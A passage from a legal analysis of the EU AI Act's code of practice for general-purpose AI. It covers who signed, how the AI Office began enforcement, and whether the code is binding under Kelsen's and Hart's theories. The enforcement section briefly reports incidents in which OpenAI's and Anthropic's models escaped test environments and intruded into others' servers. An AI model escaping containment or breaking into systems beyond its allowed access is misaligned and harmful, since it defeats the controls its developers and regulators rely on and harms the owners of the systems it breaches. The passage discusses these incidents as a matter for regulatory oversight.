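The code keeps some of the discretion that critics complain about in voluntary frameworks. Signatories still define the levels of risk they consider acceptable, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but they must justify those levels to a regulator, which may disagree.

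### Who signed and who refused

By August 2025, about 26 companies had signed the code (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The Commission's page notes that xAI must now show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

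Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Meta's complaint and the statement that the code adds no obligations can both be right. Measure 8.1 is more specific than the Act, because Article 55 does not mention the measure's four separate responsibilities. But the measure isn't a new legal obligation, because a provider can assess and reduce its risks with a different arrangement. Meta's objection becomes much stronger if officials reject every arrangement that differs from the code.

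### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how the developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

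A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined under Article 101, according to Mondaq. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model and require changes, which no outsider can do under the voluntary commitments.

The AI Office then turned to the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. These cover the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press,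 according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Unlike the 2023 pledges, the EU code sets deadlines for reporting incidents. After learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory has five days to make a first report. The dates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies met this deadline.

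It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not apply to a model that escapes during a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

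The Commission's position seems strongest for models that were already on sale when they escaped, since the exemption covers only the period before release. It is harder to defend for an unreleased model, because breaking into someone's server does not clearly count as being placed on the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and a court may have to decide.

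As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have found any provider in breach of these duties or fined one. An open letter that Uuk describes urges it to escalate enforcement if necessary, up to fining providers and removing models from the market. The letter also warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Without that capacity, a large maximum fine may deter only the breaches that companies admit or journalists discover.

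### Kelsen: a norm or only evidence

If a signatory never gives anyone the job of risk assurance, the Commission can't fine it merely for ignoring Measure 8.1. The Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess or reduce systemic risks as Article 55 requires, though the missing role would help prove this. Similarly, breaking the Highway Code's two-second rule isn't itself an offence, but it can be used as evidence of careless driving.

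Measure 8.1 of the code sets out what a provider should do, and officials can use it to judge a company's conduct. This makes the code more than evidence about whether a provider has met its duty, unlike an engineer's certificate, which records what someone did or found. The code could still be read as only evidence, because it states that it creates no obligations and a provider may comply in another way.

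The code also comes reasonably close to meeting Kelsen's test of authorised creation. The experts who drafted it had no power to legislate, but the Act provides for codes and has the Commission assess whether they are adequate. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it and nobody had to follow it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over how the standard was made and partly on the presumption of conformity given to products that met it.

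The code lacks that presumption, so the case does not settle its status. But Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine, which connects the code directly to the fine. The code therefore seems better described as a non-independent norm with a weak effect than as mere evidence. In Kelsen's terms, it imposes no duty of its own, because departing from it is never enough for a sanction.

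A non-independent norm cannot apply more widely than the norms it supports. If the exemption for testing covers an escaped model, signing the code will not give the Commission power to fine the developer for the escape. The code would then have no penalty to support, like a definition of parking in a by-law that has lost its penalty clause.

### Hart: a standard that officials use

For Hart, the code's status depends on what officials do with it, and there are signs that they treat it as more than advice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that the AI Office expects them either to have signed the code or to comply "with its three chapters another way". The Act's requirement is slightly different, because it asks non-signatories for another way of complying with the Act itself. If Mätzler's description is accurate, the code has begun to define what the duty requires.

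The Commission's report on Measure 8.1 also seems to treat the measure as legally significant. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, as lawyers interpret a statute, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality.

Officials can use a text as a standard without recognising it as law, just as a driving examiner may judge candidates by a well-known manual. In a note to *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguished mandatory legal sources, such as statutes, from permissive ones, such as the writings of a respected foreign jurist. A court may properly rely on a permissive source as a good reason for its decision but doesn't have to. The code fits the description of a permissive source well, because officials may accept it as showing compliance and must also consider alternatives.

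EU officials already accept the Act as valid law, and the Act gives the code its limited role, so the code did not need a new rule of recognition. That role could grow if officials began to criticise each other for accepting anything less than the code. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, and it has not yet ruled on the code.

### Whether the code is binding in practice

The argument that the code is binding in practice starts with how companies that don't sign are treated. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that these companies compare their measures with the code's and explain any gaps. The guidelines also warn that they may get more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. They must then persuade officials that their measures comply, when those officials have already judged the code adequate and have no harmonised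 standard to use instead. Many lawyers would advise a company to adopt the code's measures even if it doesn't sign.

The opposing argument is that providers can still comply without following the code, even if doing so is more trouble. Meta has not signed, and refusing to sign is not a breach. xAI has accepted one chapter and rejected two. A provider may also have good reasons to depart from a measure. For example, a small company might give two of the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 to the same person and pay an outside firm to check her work. If the AI Office accepted this after looking at the results, the measure would be optional in practice.

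British listed companies face a similar choice under the UK Corporate Governance Code. They must either follow its provisions on matters such as the independence of directors or explain publicly why they haven't. Most companies follow most of the provisions, partly because explaining a departure is inconvenient and investors may not like the explanation, but a company with a good explanation can lawfully depart from the code.

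The EU code seems to be optional for now, though it is a strong default for how to meet a mandatory duty. Calling it binding exaggerates the consequences of departing from it. It is more misleading to call the code voluntary without explanation, because a reader might think a company could also decline to assess its risks, when even a signatory that left the code would still have to meet Article 55.

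Whether the code remains voluntary depends on how the AI Office treats a serious alternative to it. The Office has not publicly accepted or rejected an alternative on safety, and the developers most likely to propose one are those that refused to sign. If Meta showed that a different method controlled the same risks equally well and the Commission fined it anyway, the code would be compulsory in practice. The Commission would also find such a fine hard to defend in court, because the Act expressly allows other adequate means.
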